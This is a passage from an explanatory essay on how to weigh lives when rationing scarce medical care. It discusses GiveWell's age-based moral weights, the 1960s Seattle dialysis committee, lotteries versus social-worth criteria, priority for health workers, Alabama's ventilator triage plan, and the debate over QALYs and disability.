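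Later in 2003, the budget office issued guidance, Circular A-4, telling all federal agencies not to adjust the value of a statistical life for age. A lower value for older people's lives still appeared again in 2022. The government replaced the circular in 2023 but restored the 2003 version in 2025.

### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell compares charities that do very different things, such as giving cash to poor families or medicine to children at risk of malaria, by assigning each outcome a "moral weight". GiveWell (2025) sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1. Preventing a death is worth

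- 84 for a newborn
- 127 for a one-year-old
- 134 for a child of five to nine
- 86 for a 40-year-old
- 12 for someone over 80.

A programme that saved 100 one-year-olds would therefore score 12,700, and one that saved 140 people aged 40 for the same money would score 12,040. GiveWell would prefer the first, though it would save 40 fewer people. If the second programme saved 148 people, GiveWell would prefer it instead. One 40-year-old counts for as much as seven people over 80.

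These weights have reversed since the start of 2019, when GiveWell's staff set them and valued preventing an adult's death at 85 and a child's at 48. Some staff had considered what adults earn or how personhood develops in childhood. But the staff knew little about the lives of the people the charities served, so GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people in similar circumstances.

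GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes interviews with about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana, held between May and September 2019. Interviewers asked what they would pay for a vaccine that cut the risk of dying over ten years from 20 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000. On average they offered $204 to protect a child under five and $169 to protect someone older. Interviewers also asked them to choose between programmes, for example one that saved 300 children under five and one that saved 500 people aged 19 to 40. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash* reports that, depending on the method, respondents valued a young child's life 1.1 to 1.9 times as much as an older person's. GiveWell had thought they might favour adults, who earn money and care for others.

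The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Respondents valued young children more highly than older people under every method IDinsight tried. However, only about a third of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk, and in early trials, making the vaccine 30 times as effective only roughly doubled what people would pay for it. One way of analysing the answers even implied that people over 40 had negative value to their communities, which is much more likely to reflect a fault in the method than what respondents believed.

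GiveWell first responded by valuing children and adults equally, at 100 each. In 2020 it surveyed about 70 of its largest donors to get separate figures for each age. It then gave 60% of the weight to the donors' answers, 30% to the plain number of years lost and 10% to the answers of one staff member whose views were near the median (GiveWell 2020). It used years lost in place of the African survey's results, which varied too erratically by age to use directly. Respondents to that survey had valued seven- and eight-year-olds far above six- and nine-year-olds, for no apparent reason.

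The people the charities serve influenced the age curve only through a substitute, while a few dozen wealthy donors largely determined its shape. GiveWell relied mostly on the donors' curve because it seemed the most plausible and, unlike the other sources, separated newborns from one-year-olds. It acknowledged that the donors knew little about the lives in question and were not a diverse group. The survey had more influence on how GiveWell weighed saving lives against raising incomes in general.

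The curve differs from a count of remaining years in two ways. Newborns count for 37% less than five-year-olds, although they have slightly more life ahead of them. The EPA applied the same discount to people over 70. The donors' values rose gradually from before birth through early childhood, which GiveWell found more believable than a sudden jump at birth. People between about 10 and 60 also count for a little more than their remaining years would suggest. GiveWell thought this made sense because people have dependants at roughly those ages, which is a milder form of Murray's argument from social role.

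For deaths from malaria, the value of a child under five relative to an older person rose from 0.56 under the staff's weights to 1 after the African survey and about 1.6 after the donor survey and a later update, though nothing about children had changed. The effect on grants was smaller than these increases suggest. GiveWell said the 2019 changes had no major effect on that year's recommendations, and the 2020 weights raised the estimated cost-effectiveness of three large health charities, relative to cash transfers, by only 4% to 13%. A weight for age matters less when the choice is between saving a child and giving a family money than when it is between saving a child and saving someone else.

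Open Philanthropy, another large funder, based its approach to valuing deaths on GiveWell's weights. GiveWell still used them when it last updated its explanation in July 2025, though it called them unsatisfactory and said they lacked a clear rationale. That year it commissioned new research in Kenya and India. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the Kenyan results were much like those of 2019, and that about a quarter of respondents would not give up one child's life for any number of cash transfers. The new questions mostly compared health with money rather than one age with another, so the age curve still depends mainly on what the donors said in 2020.

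## The Seattle committee that judged patients' social worth

Murray deliberately left occupation and income out of the DALY. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle considered both when deciding which kidney patients would get life-saving treatment. Its members were judging social worth, a person's overall value to society as others see it.

### How the committee chose

Dialysis machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Until 1960, each connection to a machine destroyed an artery and a vein, so the machines could help only people who needed a few treatments. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) describes how the Seattle doctor Belding Scribner solved this with a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm. The first person to receive one, a machinist close to death, lived another 11 years. An outpatient centre opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough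 for about nine patients.

The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described the selection process in Life magazine. A board of physicians first removed anyone who was medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. On the doctors' advice, the committee also excluded people over 45, who were more likely to develop other serious illnesses, and children, whom the treatment might terrify. The doctors added that accepting children would mean rejecting parents. The committee then limited treatment to residents of Washington state, because their taxes had helped pay for the research. Each remaining candidate had about a one in four chance of a place.

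The seven members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They served unpaid and anonymously, and knew the patients only by number. The doctors gave them no guidelines for choosing among eligible patients, so they made their own list of factors: age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance and future potential.

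Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates. One candidate was a housewife from Walla Walla whose family could not afford to move to Seattle. A committee member who was also a housewife said that if they wanted the greatest service to society, they should consider the chemist and the accountant, who had the best education. According to Sanford, the banker replied that these two had already provided for their families, so their deaths would not burden society. The committee chose an aircraft worker with six children and a businessman with three, whose church work the surgeon took as a sign of character.

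The members considered both what a patient would contribute by living and what burden he would leave by dying, two standards that often conflict. Alexander concluded that a candidate would do best to father many children, throw away all his money and fall ill when few others were competing for treatment.

Counting dependants isn't unreasonable in itself, since losing a parent harms a child. A system that maximises welfare would add that harm to the total without giving the parent's own life any extra weight. But the harm would have to be very large to justify saving one parent over several other people. If each child's loss of a parent counted as a tenth of a death, the death of the aircraft worker, who had six children, would count as 1.6 deaths, which is less than the deaths of two childless patients.

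Some of those choosing patients also used social facts to predict how well a patient would do on treatment. The labour leader said that a man's job and wealth didn't matter to him, but he thought religion and a large family would help a patient keep to the treatment. The *Harveian Oration 2025* (2025) recalls that Stanley Shaldon, who ran an early programme at London's Royal Free Hospital, also thought patients with a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income were best suited to long-term dialysis.

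Sanford reports that patients were also expected to guarantee payment of $10,000 a year for three years. The town of Shelton held pancake breakfasts and bake sales to raise the sum for a young milkman, who got his place. A war veteran who did not want his neighbours' charity withdrew his application.

### Criticism and the end of the shortage

In 1967 David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier attacked this way of choosing in an influential law review article. Sanford quotes their charge that the committee measured people by a "middle-class suburban value system". They thought it would have rejected creative nonconformists, which made the Pacific Northwest no place "for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Fox and Swazey, two later historians of the committee, describe its preferred candidate similarly. Futility Closet's *The Seattle God Committee* (2011) quotes their account of someone who had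 succeeded through hard work, went to church, joined groups and took part in community affairs.

Sanders and Dukeminier accepted that the doctors might have needed wide discretion while dialysis was experimental. They argued that once it was an established treatment, justice required an open and fair procedure. They compared the patients to people in an overcrowded lifeboat, for whom American courts had suggested drawing lots. They did not know which procedure was best, but thought any of the alternatives they considered was better than comparing candidates' social worth case by case.

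The committee stopped selecting patients in 1971, when state money, private insurance and donations could cover everyone doctors referred and found medically eligible. In October 1972 President Nixon signed a law that extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most Americans with permanent kidney failure. The law removed the need to choose between kidney patients, but it cost far more than anyone had predicted. By Sanford's figures, the programme grew from about 16,000 patients and $229 million in 1974 to 437,000 patients and $23.9 billion in 2007.

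Poorer countries still have to choose which patients get dialysis. *End-stage kidney disease and rationing of kidney replacement therapy* reports that a hospital in South Africa's Free State province offered dialysis to 82 of 267 patients between 2016 and 2018. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes a committee in the Western Cape that places patients in three priority categories using both medical and social factors. Unlike the Seattle committee, it follows published rules and allows patients to appeal.

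### Rescher's defence of social worth

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought a committee should consider what patients contribute to society. An essay from Queensborough Community College sets out the five criteria in his 1969 article, *The Allocation of Exotic Lifesaving Therapy*:

- the likelihood that treatment will succeed
- life expectancy
- family responsibilities
- probable future contributions
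- past services

Rescher argued mainly that society "invests" a scarce resource in each patient it treats, and may therefore consider the probable return. He also thought that fairness requires society to recognise a patient's past services, even if the patient will do nothing more for anyone.

*Whose Life Should We Save When Technology Is Scarce?*, a 1986 newspaper article, describes how Rescher turned the criteria into a points system that gives equal weight to medical and non-medical factors. Other things being equal, a mother of four comes before a middle-aged bachelor, and a brilliant surgeon may come before a skilled labourer. The patients with the most points then enter a lottery. If ten patients need treatment, five machines are available, and seven patients score highly enough to qualify, each of the seven has a 5 in 7 chance of treatment and the other three have none. Rescher wanted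 the lottery because he thought every points system was imperfect.

The Seattle committee's own rules show a weakness in the investment argument. If Washington's taxpayers deserved priority because they had paid for the research, a labourer who had paid his taxes had invested too, and it isn't obvious why the return should go to whoever is most useful to others.

Marc Basson, a utilitarian whom the Queensborough essay also discusses, replied that even people who score badly gain from living among more productive survivors. That may be true of taxpayers who never fall ill, but it doesn't help the labourer who dies because of his low score, which he could probably have predicted when the rule was made.

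### A lottery among the medically eligible

The Seattle members seriously discussed drawing straws at their first meeting, and the surgeon almost voted for it. The theologian Paul Ramsey defended random selection in *The Patient as a Person* (1970). In a passage quoted by Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, he argues that one person's life can't be traded against another's worth, and that in any case "we have no way of knowing" how to estimate anybody's social worth.

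James Childress made a fuller case in *Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?* He would first let doctors decide who could benefit, then choose among those patients by lottery or in order of arrival. According to the Queensborough essay, he argued that ranking people by usefulness reduces them to their social roles, and that patients could no longer trust doctors who did it. He also thought losing a lottery would be easier to bear than hearing one's life was worth too little. Rich people would face the same odds as everyone else, which might encourage them to pay for more machines.

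Childress also argued, less convincingly, that rational people who did not know their own talents would choose a lottery. With ten patients and five machines, someone equally likely to be any of the ten has a 1 in 2 chance of survival whether the hospital draws lots or ranks patients by usefulness. If the useful patients then save other people's lives, ranking gives that person a better chance overall. They would prefer the lottery only if they distrusted the people doing the ranking or objected to being ranked.

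Rescher thought a pure lottery ignored considerations that deserve some weight. *Rationality and allocating scarce medical resources* (1995) similarly argues that lotteries easily lead to choices that are irrational when judged from outside the procedure. For instance, a lottery might pass over the only doctor in an isolated town during an epidemic.

In cases like this, Childress would make an exception for someone so indispensable that the hospital would be willing to take a machine away from a patient already using it. He gave wartime examples, such as a president or a scientist whose research was essential to national survival. Few people would disconnect a patient to make room for a successful executive, so this test excludes most claims of social worth.

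At least one American hospital did use a lottery. *91 Patients selected for dialysis*, an extract from a 1969 Columbia Law Review article, describes how the Los Angeles County–USC Medical Center put patients' names into a hat each week and drew until its programme was full. Six to ten people with urgent need might be waiting, and losers stayed in for later draws. But social worth still counted, because the hospital excluded alcoholics and criminals beforehand, and its doctors could send an especially "deserving" loser to another hospital that judged patients' social worth.

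### Saving a nurse and saving a scientist

Instrumental value is a person's usefulness for a specific urgent task. Suppose a hospital can save either one nurse or three other patients, and the nurse will then save four people who would otherwise die. Treating her saves five lives, while treating the others saves three. The decision rule still gives every life a weight of 1, because the nurse's advantage comes entirely from the four people she will save.

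Suppose a hospital saves one scientist and lets two strangers die. Unless she is about to finish work that will save lives, the hospital must be basing its choice on either her prestige or a benefit that nobody can estimate. Some language models have also favoured a scientist in such choices.

The nurse's case is only as strong as its assumptions. Let *k* be the number of people she could save, *q* the probability that she recovers in time to save them, and *r* the probability that nobody else could do her work. If she recovers, treating her saves

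1 + *k* × *q* × *r*

lives on average. With *k* = 4, *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.9, the total is 4.2, so she should come before three other patients. If there is only a 0.3 chance that she returns in time and a 0.5 chance that nobody could replace her, the total falls to 1.6. She would still come before one other patient, but not before two.

The formula shows why the task must be urgent, the effect probable and the person hard to replace. Rescher's surgeon may save hundreds of patients over a career, but if a colleague would otherwise operate on most of them, his survival saves few extra lives. A scientist's death may only delay a discovery that others would make a year later. Her supporters could still claim a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a million people, an expected 100 lives, which would outweigh a whole ward. Nobody could check either number, so people could choose numbers that gave the answer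 they wanted. A hospital should therefore require evidence for a specific effect before counting it against several patients who would certainly die.

It would also have to count the usefulness of the other patients. If one of the three is a paramedic, the comparison changes again.

Military doctors applied this reasoning in the 1940s, when penicillin was new and scarce. Persad and colleagues write that an expert committee gave the drug to American soldiers before civilians, partly according to how quickly the soldiers could return to duty. Persad and colleagues accept instrumental value where someone is "genuinely indispensable", but they warn that people will abuse the criterion, as some students abused deferments from military service. They also think the person's work must relate to the shortage. Funeral directors may help to protect public health in an influenza epidemic, but that gives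 them no claim to an intensive-care bed in an ordinary shortage.

### Priority for health workers during COVID-19

*Systemising triage* found that three of the pandemic guidelines it compared, from Canada, Pakistan and Britain, gave health workers priority for intensive care. The stated reason was that these workers could save others, with no claim that their lives were worth more. The British Medical Association's list was much longer than the other two, and included people who maintained critical infrastructure, produced medicines or did administrative work. A longer list makes it harder to show that each person on it is irreplaceable.

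The argument was hard to apply to ventilators. A nurse who is ill enough to need one may take weeks or months to recover, and the wave of infections may have passed by then. If she needs the ventilator for 30 days, and three other patients could have used it for 10 days each, she is especially unlikely to return in time to make up for their deaths. An ethics committee of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had anticipated the problem in a 2009 draft on influenza. Sanford reports that the committee rejected broad social worth as a criterion, citing the "public firestorm" over Seattle, and called priority for key workers highly controversial. It wanted good evidence that such priority was necessary and would work.

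The case for vaccinating health workers first is much stronger, because a vaccine can keep a nurse at work during the outbreak. *Queue questions* adds that it may stop her from infecting vulnerable patients. The formula's *q* is therefore high, and vaccinating her early delays protection for other people but doesn't make it certain that several of them will die.

Supporters of priority for health workers also had reasons besides future usefulness. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* argues that it may be unfair to ask people to risk infection, perhaps without proper protection, and then give them little chance of treatment. Workers who expect this may also stay at home. *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols* found that members of the public were willing to favour health workers in a tie, partly out of gratitude. Gratitude seems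 a good reason to choose a nurse over one patient with the same prospects, but it is a poor reason to let three patients die to save her, since they did not create the risk she took.

Giving priority to useful patients can easily turn back into judging social worth. *What if some patients are more "important" than others?* considers priority for political leaders, whom institutions may need, but also for famous people who give many others pleasure. A leader might occasionally meet the three conditions, but a singer would not, even if many fans would grieve, because no one's life depends on the singer's performances.

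### Bias, prediction and using people as means

Three decades after the committee began, the Los Angeles Times interviewed its two surviving members for *Questions of Life and Death*. The newspaper reported that middle-aged, middle-class white men had had the best chance of acceptance. John Darrah, the minister, said the members were never conscious of any bias, but that a committee of such people would naturally tend that way. In 1963, a middle-aged Asian-American man whom the committee had rejected for his age came to a meeting with his lawyer. The members were so shaken that they broke their own age limit and accepted him. Other patients over the limit, whom the members knew only by number, had no such chance.

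Cordeiro-Rodrigues (2022), in *Operative public values as a tool for healthcare decisions*, replies with the good point that medical criteria are biased too, since poverty and discrimination lower people's chances of survival. He recommends more diverse committees that apply values most of a society shares. McDonnell, Idler and Wilk (2024), in *Exploring Early Barriers to Kidney Transplant*, interviewed 39 American dialysis workers and found that most said they referred every patient for a transplant, but in practice gave more time and support to "ideal" patients.

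This is a reason to correct medical criteria for bias, but adding social worth would introduce another source of bias. Relying on widely shared values also protects unconventional people poorly, as Sanders and Dukeminier's example of Thoreau suggests. Cordeiro-Rodrigues would give low priority to people convicted of serious crimes. In Seattle, Darrah successfully argued against excluding candidates with criminal records, because he cared more about what a person was now and could become.

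Cordeiro-Rodrigues responds to the problem of prediction by arguing that doctors also have to act on incomplete information in an emergency. Basson thought a permanent committee could learn from its mistakes, but it can only discover that it overestimated someone it saved. If it rejects a patient as unpromising and he dies, it never finds out what he would have done with his life. A hospital, by contrast, can check its survival forecasts against what happens to the patients it treats.

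Childress's objection that ranking treats people as means needs qualifying. The labour leader said the committee in effect asked its patients, "Now, what can you do for us?" But the committee did not use the patients it rejected as means, because their deaths helped only by freeing a machine, which would have been just as free if they had never fallen ill. They could instead complain that the committee judged them less worth saving. Giving priority to an indispensable nurse largely avoids this complaint, since the hospital can tell the other patients that it counted their lives equally with hers and with those of the people she would save.

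It is harder to say the same for a car with failed brakes. Suppose it must kill either a nurse on her way to work or three pedestrians, and four patients will die if she does not arrive. Under a rule that counts only lives, the car should kill the pedestrians, because three deaths are fewer than five. But it would then be killing three people instead of one to rescue four others, much as Woollard's car would run over a trapped pedestrian to get its patient to hospital. Anyone who thinks Woollard's car must stop should doubt that the nurse's usefulness could justify killing the three pedestrians.

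## Weighting by intelligence or disability

For about ten years, Alabama had an emergency plan that listed severe intellectual disability as a reason to withhold a ventilator. Like the Seattle committee, doctors who followed it would have considered what patients could do in life as well as whether treatment would work. The state disowned the plan in April 2020, after disability groups complained to the federal government.

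### Alabama's ventilator plan

The rules were in the State of Alabama's *Criteria for Mechanical Ventilator Triage Following Proclamation of Mass-Casualty Respiratory Emergency* (2010). They would apply only if the governor proclaimed an emergency in which mass respiratory failure threatened to exhaust the supply of ventilators. Every hospital would then start with Tier 1, under which doctors would not offer ventilators to patients with end-stage organ failure.

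One entry under that heading covered people with neurological conditions whose organs were working. It said that people with "severe mental retardation", an older term for intellectual disability, "may be poor candidates for ventilator support", as might people with advanced dementia or severe brain injury. A few lines later, it called people with severe or profound intellectual disability "unlikely candidates". But it also noted that people with intellectual disabilities now lived into their sixties on average, and that people with significant neurological impairments could be happy. Doctors were supposed to consider a patient's earlier functioning and likely recovery, not the diagnosis. Functioning included the patient's social, intellectual and professional life.

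If the shortage got worse, a hospital could move to Tier 2 and take ventilators away from patients with any of the Tier 1 conditions. Tier 3 allowed age limits.

In March 2020 the Center for Public Representation (2020), a disability-rights group, said the plan ordered hospitals to "not offer mechanical ventilator support for patients" with severe or profound intellectual disability. That description combines the instruction at the top of Tier 1 with a phrase from the more tentatively worded neurological entry. But a doctor running out of ventilators could easily have read the plan the same way.

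The civil-rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced on 8 April that it had settled the matter. According to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), the state had already issued new guidelines in February, but the 2010 plan was still on some of its websites, and it was unclear whether parts still applied. Alabama agreed to remove the links and state publicly that the plan was not in effect. It also promised not to single out particular disabilities for worse treatment or set strict age cutoffs in future guidelines, and not to interpret the current ones that way. The office closed the case without finding the state liable, so the settlement did not establish that the plan was illegal.

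The replacement, the Alabama Department of Public Health's *Alabama Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines* (2020), recognises every person's equal moral worth regardless of "functional ability". It gives priority to patients treatment is most likely to save. The old plan also measured chances of survival, using a separate score for organ failure. Adding intellectual disability as a criterion made sense only if it lowered the chance of survival in a way the score missed, or if it made survival worth less.

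### Usefulness and wellbeing

One could argue for giving intelligent people more weight because of their usefulness, wellbeing or moral status. Usefulness is the weakest of these reasons, since most intelligent people have no urgent task that nobody else could do.

The argument from wellbeing is that intelligent people get more out of life. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, because people who know both intellectual and bodily pleasures prefer the intellectual ones. If Mill was right, Socrates would lose more by dying. In the decision rule, his loss, ℓ, would be larger, but his weight, *w*, would still be 1.

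Mill's test is less fair than it looks, since Socrates has never lived as the fool does and can't tell how much someone with an intellectual disability enjoys music, a meal or a sister's visit. A gifted person may also be lonely or depressed. Even if intelligence did improve life on average, a machine should let three people die to save Socrates only if a year of his life were more than three times as good as a year of anyone else's, assuming all four had equally long to live.

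### Higher moral status

Most people would save one human rather than three mice. Many philosophers explain this by saying that the human's greater mental capacities give the human a higher moral status. But humans also differ in mental capacity, so a defender of this explanation has to say why those differences should not affect their moral status.

Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* (1979) describes an imaginary society that tests everyone's intelligence and enslaves people who score below 100. Singer objects that people's most important interests, such as avoiding pain and having enough to eat, do not depend on their scores. He gives equal weight to equal interests, including those of animals. However, he thinks killing is usually worse when the victim is a person, which he defines as a being that is aware of itself as existing over time and so can have wishes about its future. An adult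 of below-average intelligence is as much a person in this sense as a physicist is. A human with a profound impairment may not be a person in this sense, and Singer denies that being human makes up for this.

Jeff McMahan reaches a similar result in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He thinks that for beings below a threshold of mental capacity, the wrongness of killing depends on how much they lose. A being loses less if it has little good ahead of it, or if memory and foresight connect it only weakly to its future self. Beings above the threshold are persons, and he thinks killing any of them is equally wrong, however intelligent they are. In *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008), McMahan acknowledged that equality among all humans is hard to defend if mental capacities determine status.

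In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees, so the same pain counts for more in a person than in a dog, and for more in a dog than in a fish. In principle, this view could rank humans too. Kagan avoids most of that ranking by arguing that workable moral rules need only a few broad levels, because people cannot measure one another's capacities finely, and that ordinary adults therefore share a level. That argument would weaken if a machine could measure capacities precisely. Kagan also suggests that a human who could have been a person has a somewhat higher status than an animal with the same abilities, but a lower one than an actual person.

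Even then, the machine would have no obvious way to turn a measurement into a weight. Suppose it had to save either one person with an IQ of 130 or two people with IQs of 70, and it used the scores as weights. The two would count for 140 together, so the machine would save them. But IQ scores only measure how far people are from the average, which testers set at 100 by convention. If they set the average at 500 and stretched the scale to match, the same people might score 700 and 300. The two would then count for 600 together, and the machine would save the one person instead.

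### Equal status above a threshold

John Rawls explained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) how people can be equal despite having unequal abilities. He gave the example of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are closer to the centre. He called this kind of feature a range property. He thought people are owed equal justice if they have at least a minimal capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good, no matter how far their abilities exceed that minimum.

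Infants qualify because they will normally develop these capacities. Rawls admitted that people who permanently lack them "may present a difficulty", but left the problem unsolved. His theory neither excludes these people nor guarantees them anything, because he claimed only that the capacities are sufficient for equal justice, not that they are necessary.

Richard Arneson and others have objected that the circle example shows only that a range property is possible, not why being inside the circle should matter when distance from its centre does not. If a minimal capacity for moral thought gives people their status, a greater capacity might give them more.

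Ian Carter answered this objection in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011). He argued that respecting people as agents means treating them as opaque, so once they meet the minimum, others should not look inside them to measure their abilities. This gives a reason to ignore differences above the minimum. It also implies that a machine would wrong patients by scoring their intelligence, whatever it did with the scores. People below the minimum do not qualify for this kind of respect. They may have other claims, such as a claim to care, but Carter's argument does not show that those claims are equal to everyone else's. Finding out who falls below the minimum also requires measuring people's abilities.

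Jeremy Waldron extends equality furthest, in *One Another's Equals* (2017). He bases it on several capacities together, including reason, moral agency and the ability to love, and treats each as a range property. He includes profoundly disabled people by considering the whole course of a human life. In his view, someone who never develops these capacities has suffered a misfortune within a human life and is not a lesser kind of being. McMahan's earlier work contains the objection that a person whose genes never allowed such capacities had no potential to lose. Singer would add that Waldron favours his own species. Waldron's account is partly religious, and readers who do not share his faith may find it less convincing on this point than elsewhere.

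None of these six philosophers would want a hospital to give a clever adult more weight than an ordinary one. They disagree about people with the most profound impairments, a much smaller group. Alabama's plan reached well beyond that group. Many people with severe intellectual disabilities know who they are, look forward to things and love their families, so even Singer would count them as persons.

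### How a machine can discount disabled people without measuring intelligence

Even without the neurological entry, Alabama's plan would still have disadvantaged some disabled patients. Its organ-failure score included the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to assess consciousness by testing how patients open their eyes, speak and move. A fully conscious patient who has never been able to speak in words might lose three of the scale's 15 points, which would add two points to the organ-failure score. If the rest of the score came to 6, the total would rise to 8, and a patient who could otherwise have got a ventilator straight away would get one only if enough were left.

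Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) can have a similar effect on a larger scale. A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a score for health, from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). *Bursting Bubbles?* explains that researchers usually get the scores by asking members of the public to imagine having a condition. If people would typically trade two years of being blind for one year of full health, a year with blindness scores 0.5. Common questionnaires ask about washing, dressing and usual activities, so a person with an intellectual disability who needs help with these can get a low score even if nobody has tested their intelligence.

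Suppose two patients need the same ventilator, and each would live another 20 years with it. One would have a health score of 1.0 and the other, who has a lifelong disability, a score of 0.6. Saving the first gains 20 QALYs and saving the second gains 12, so a machine that maximises QALYs saves the first. Its designers weighted both patients equally, but the health scores make the first count 1.67 times as much. The table shows how many disabled patients it would take to outweigh one patient who would gain 20 years in full health.

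| Disabled patient's health score | Years gained | QALYs gained | Patients needed to outweigh the healthy one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | Two |
| 0.6 | 15 | 9 | Three |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | Four |
| −0.1 | 20 | −2 | No number |

In the second row, the machine would let two disabled people die to save one person in full health. The last row is possible because the public rates some conditions as worse than death. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, points out that extending the life of someone in such a state counts as a loss, although patients themselves usually consider their lives well worth living. A machine that followed these scores strictly would let such a patient die even if it had a spare ventilator.

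### The double-jeopardy objection

In *QALYfying the value of life*, John Harris (1987) made the best-known objection to QALYs. He imagined an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia and a rival for treatment who would recover completely but live only about five more years. Both want to live equally strongly. If the rival is treated because that gains more QALYs, the the accident victim suffers twice, first from the accident and then from losing the treatment because of the resulting disability. Harris called this double jeopardy.

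Harris did not object to using QALYs to choose between two treatments for one patient. Someone may prefer one healthy year to three years of severe discomfort without having to think that another person's healthy year should come before their own three. Harris also showed how adding up years can sacrifice several people for one. Six patients would each gain a year from treatment, and a seventh, George, would gain seven years but costs five times as much to treat as each of the others. Maximising QALYs means treating George and letting the six die. Harris thought a hospital that cannot save everyone should save as many lives as it can, without showing any preference based on quality of life or life expectancy.

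Alan Williams, who had championed QALYs, replied that the same improvement in health should have equal value whoever gets it. He and Harris both appealed to equality, but Williams applied it to health improvements and Harris to people. *The Double Jeopardy Objection to QALYs* (2014) defends Williams's side by noting that QALYs only favour treatments that do more good, and do not penalise patients for having been badly off. If treatment would save a disabled patient's life and also cure the disability, QALYs count the healthy years that follow in full.

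Dan Brock, as quoted in *Disability, discrimination and death*, thought that giving weight to disability in life-saving decisions would conflict with "the equal moral worth of persons". The article replies that a worse outcome makes a treatment less valuable without making the patient less valuable. That distinction is fair when a patient is choosing between two drugs, but it is less comforting to a patient who is dying because the hospital chose to save someone healthier.

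### Choosing without knowing who will be disabled

*Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (Singer, McKie and colleagues, 1995) is the fullest reply to Harris. Pomona College's course notes, *QALYs and the original position*, set out the main steps. Using QALYs often favors disabled people when a treatment improves health without saving a life, because their health has more room to improve. Singer and colleagues accepted that disabled people can lose out when lives are at stake, but argued that self-interested people who did not know whether they would be disabled would still choose to save whoever had the most to gain from survival.

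The notes add a calculation that Singer and colleagues did not use. Someone equally likely to be either of the two ventilator patients would gain an average of 10 QALYs (half of 20) if the hospital saves the healthier one. With a coin toss, the average would be 8, because that person would have a quarter chance of gaining 20 and a quarter chance of gaining 12.

Harris replied that everyone has the same interest in going on living, so people who did not know who they were would have no reason to prefer saving the healthier patient. He also distrusted the method because people choosing this way might accept an injustice such as slavery. He argued that under QALYs only half the population would be eligible for survival, while under random selection everyone would be. In *Another peep behind the veil*, McKie, Kuhse and colleagues answered that a person eligible for a coin toss still has only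 a 50% chance of survival.

They were right about the coin toss, but the larger argument has two weaknesses. First, it rests on an unexamined score of 0.6. If people who live with the disability would rate their own lives at 0.95, the coin toss is worth 9.75 QALYs and choosing the healthier patient is worth 10, and a gain of 0.25 QALYs is a weak reason to give up equal chances. Second, the argument works only if people ignore whether they have a disability, which many of them have always known. Everyone can benefit from priority for the young at some stage of life, but a person born with an intellectual disability would never benefit from priority for people without one.

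Some evidence supports the claim that disabled people often gain from QALYs. Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) found that disabled patients had better results than non-disabled ones in 9 of 11 published cost-effectiveness analyses, and concluded that such analyses do not appear to disadvantage disabled people inherently. Eleven analyses are a small sample, however. Deciding which drugs a health service should buy also differs from deciding which of two patients gets a hospital's only ventilator, so the result doesn't answer Harris's objection about choosing whose life to save.

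### Repairing the measure

One solution is to count every year of life gained equally, whatever the patient's health. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that assesses drug prices, reports this measure alongside QALYs. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Tufts' Joshua Cohen Talks About Quality-Adjusted Life Years* calls it the equal value of life years gained. Both ventilator patients would then gain 20 years, and the hospital could choose between them by tossing a coin.

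The equal life-years measure still disadvantages patients whose disability shortens their lives. A patient who would gain 15 years would lose to one who would gain 20, whatever their health scores. The measure also ignores how well patients live during the added years. If one drug would give a disabled patient 20 more years with the same disability, and another would give her 20 more years and cure it, the measure gives no reason to prefer the cure. This supports ICER's argument, in its reply to a federal report against QALYs, that patients deserve to know whether a treatment improves their quality of life.

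Giving extra credit for the cure creates another problem. If her 20 years of life count for 20 and the cure adds 8, saving her counts for 28, while saving someone who was already healthy counts for 20. The hospital would then prefer to save her, although both patients would live equally long and equally well. Any measure that counts disabled and healthy years equally when saving a life, but also rewards cures, has this problem.

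*A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* describes a more technical repair called GRACE, which values a year of life by how much money a person would give up for it. A permanent disability may lower the benefit of an extra year, but in this model it lowers the benefit of spending money by the same proportion. Under one common assumption about people's attitudes to risk, the two effects cancel out and the disabled patient's year is worth as much as anyone's, but the repair fails without that assumption. Willingness to pay would also be an odd reason for a hospital to treat disabled and non-disabled patients equally, since their claim to a ventilator doesn't depend on what they would pay.

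A simpler solution is to use different measures for different decisions. A hospital could use QALYs to choose the best treatment for a patient, and count only lives and chances of survival when choosing between patients. It would then have to accept some bad trade-offs, such as giving equal chances to a patient who would live for 20 years and another who would live for one year.

### Current American rules

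American law has moved towards this division. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, quoted in a letter from AAFA (2023), a charity for people with asthma and allergies, bars Medicare from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding what to cover. It also bars similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. The ban does not apply to Medicaid, which covers many disabled people on low incomes, or to veterans' health care.

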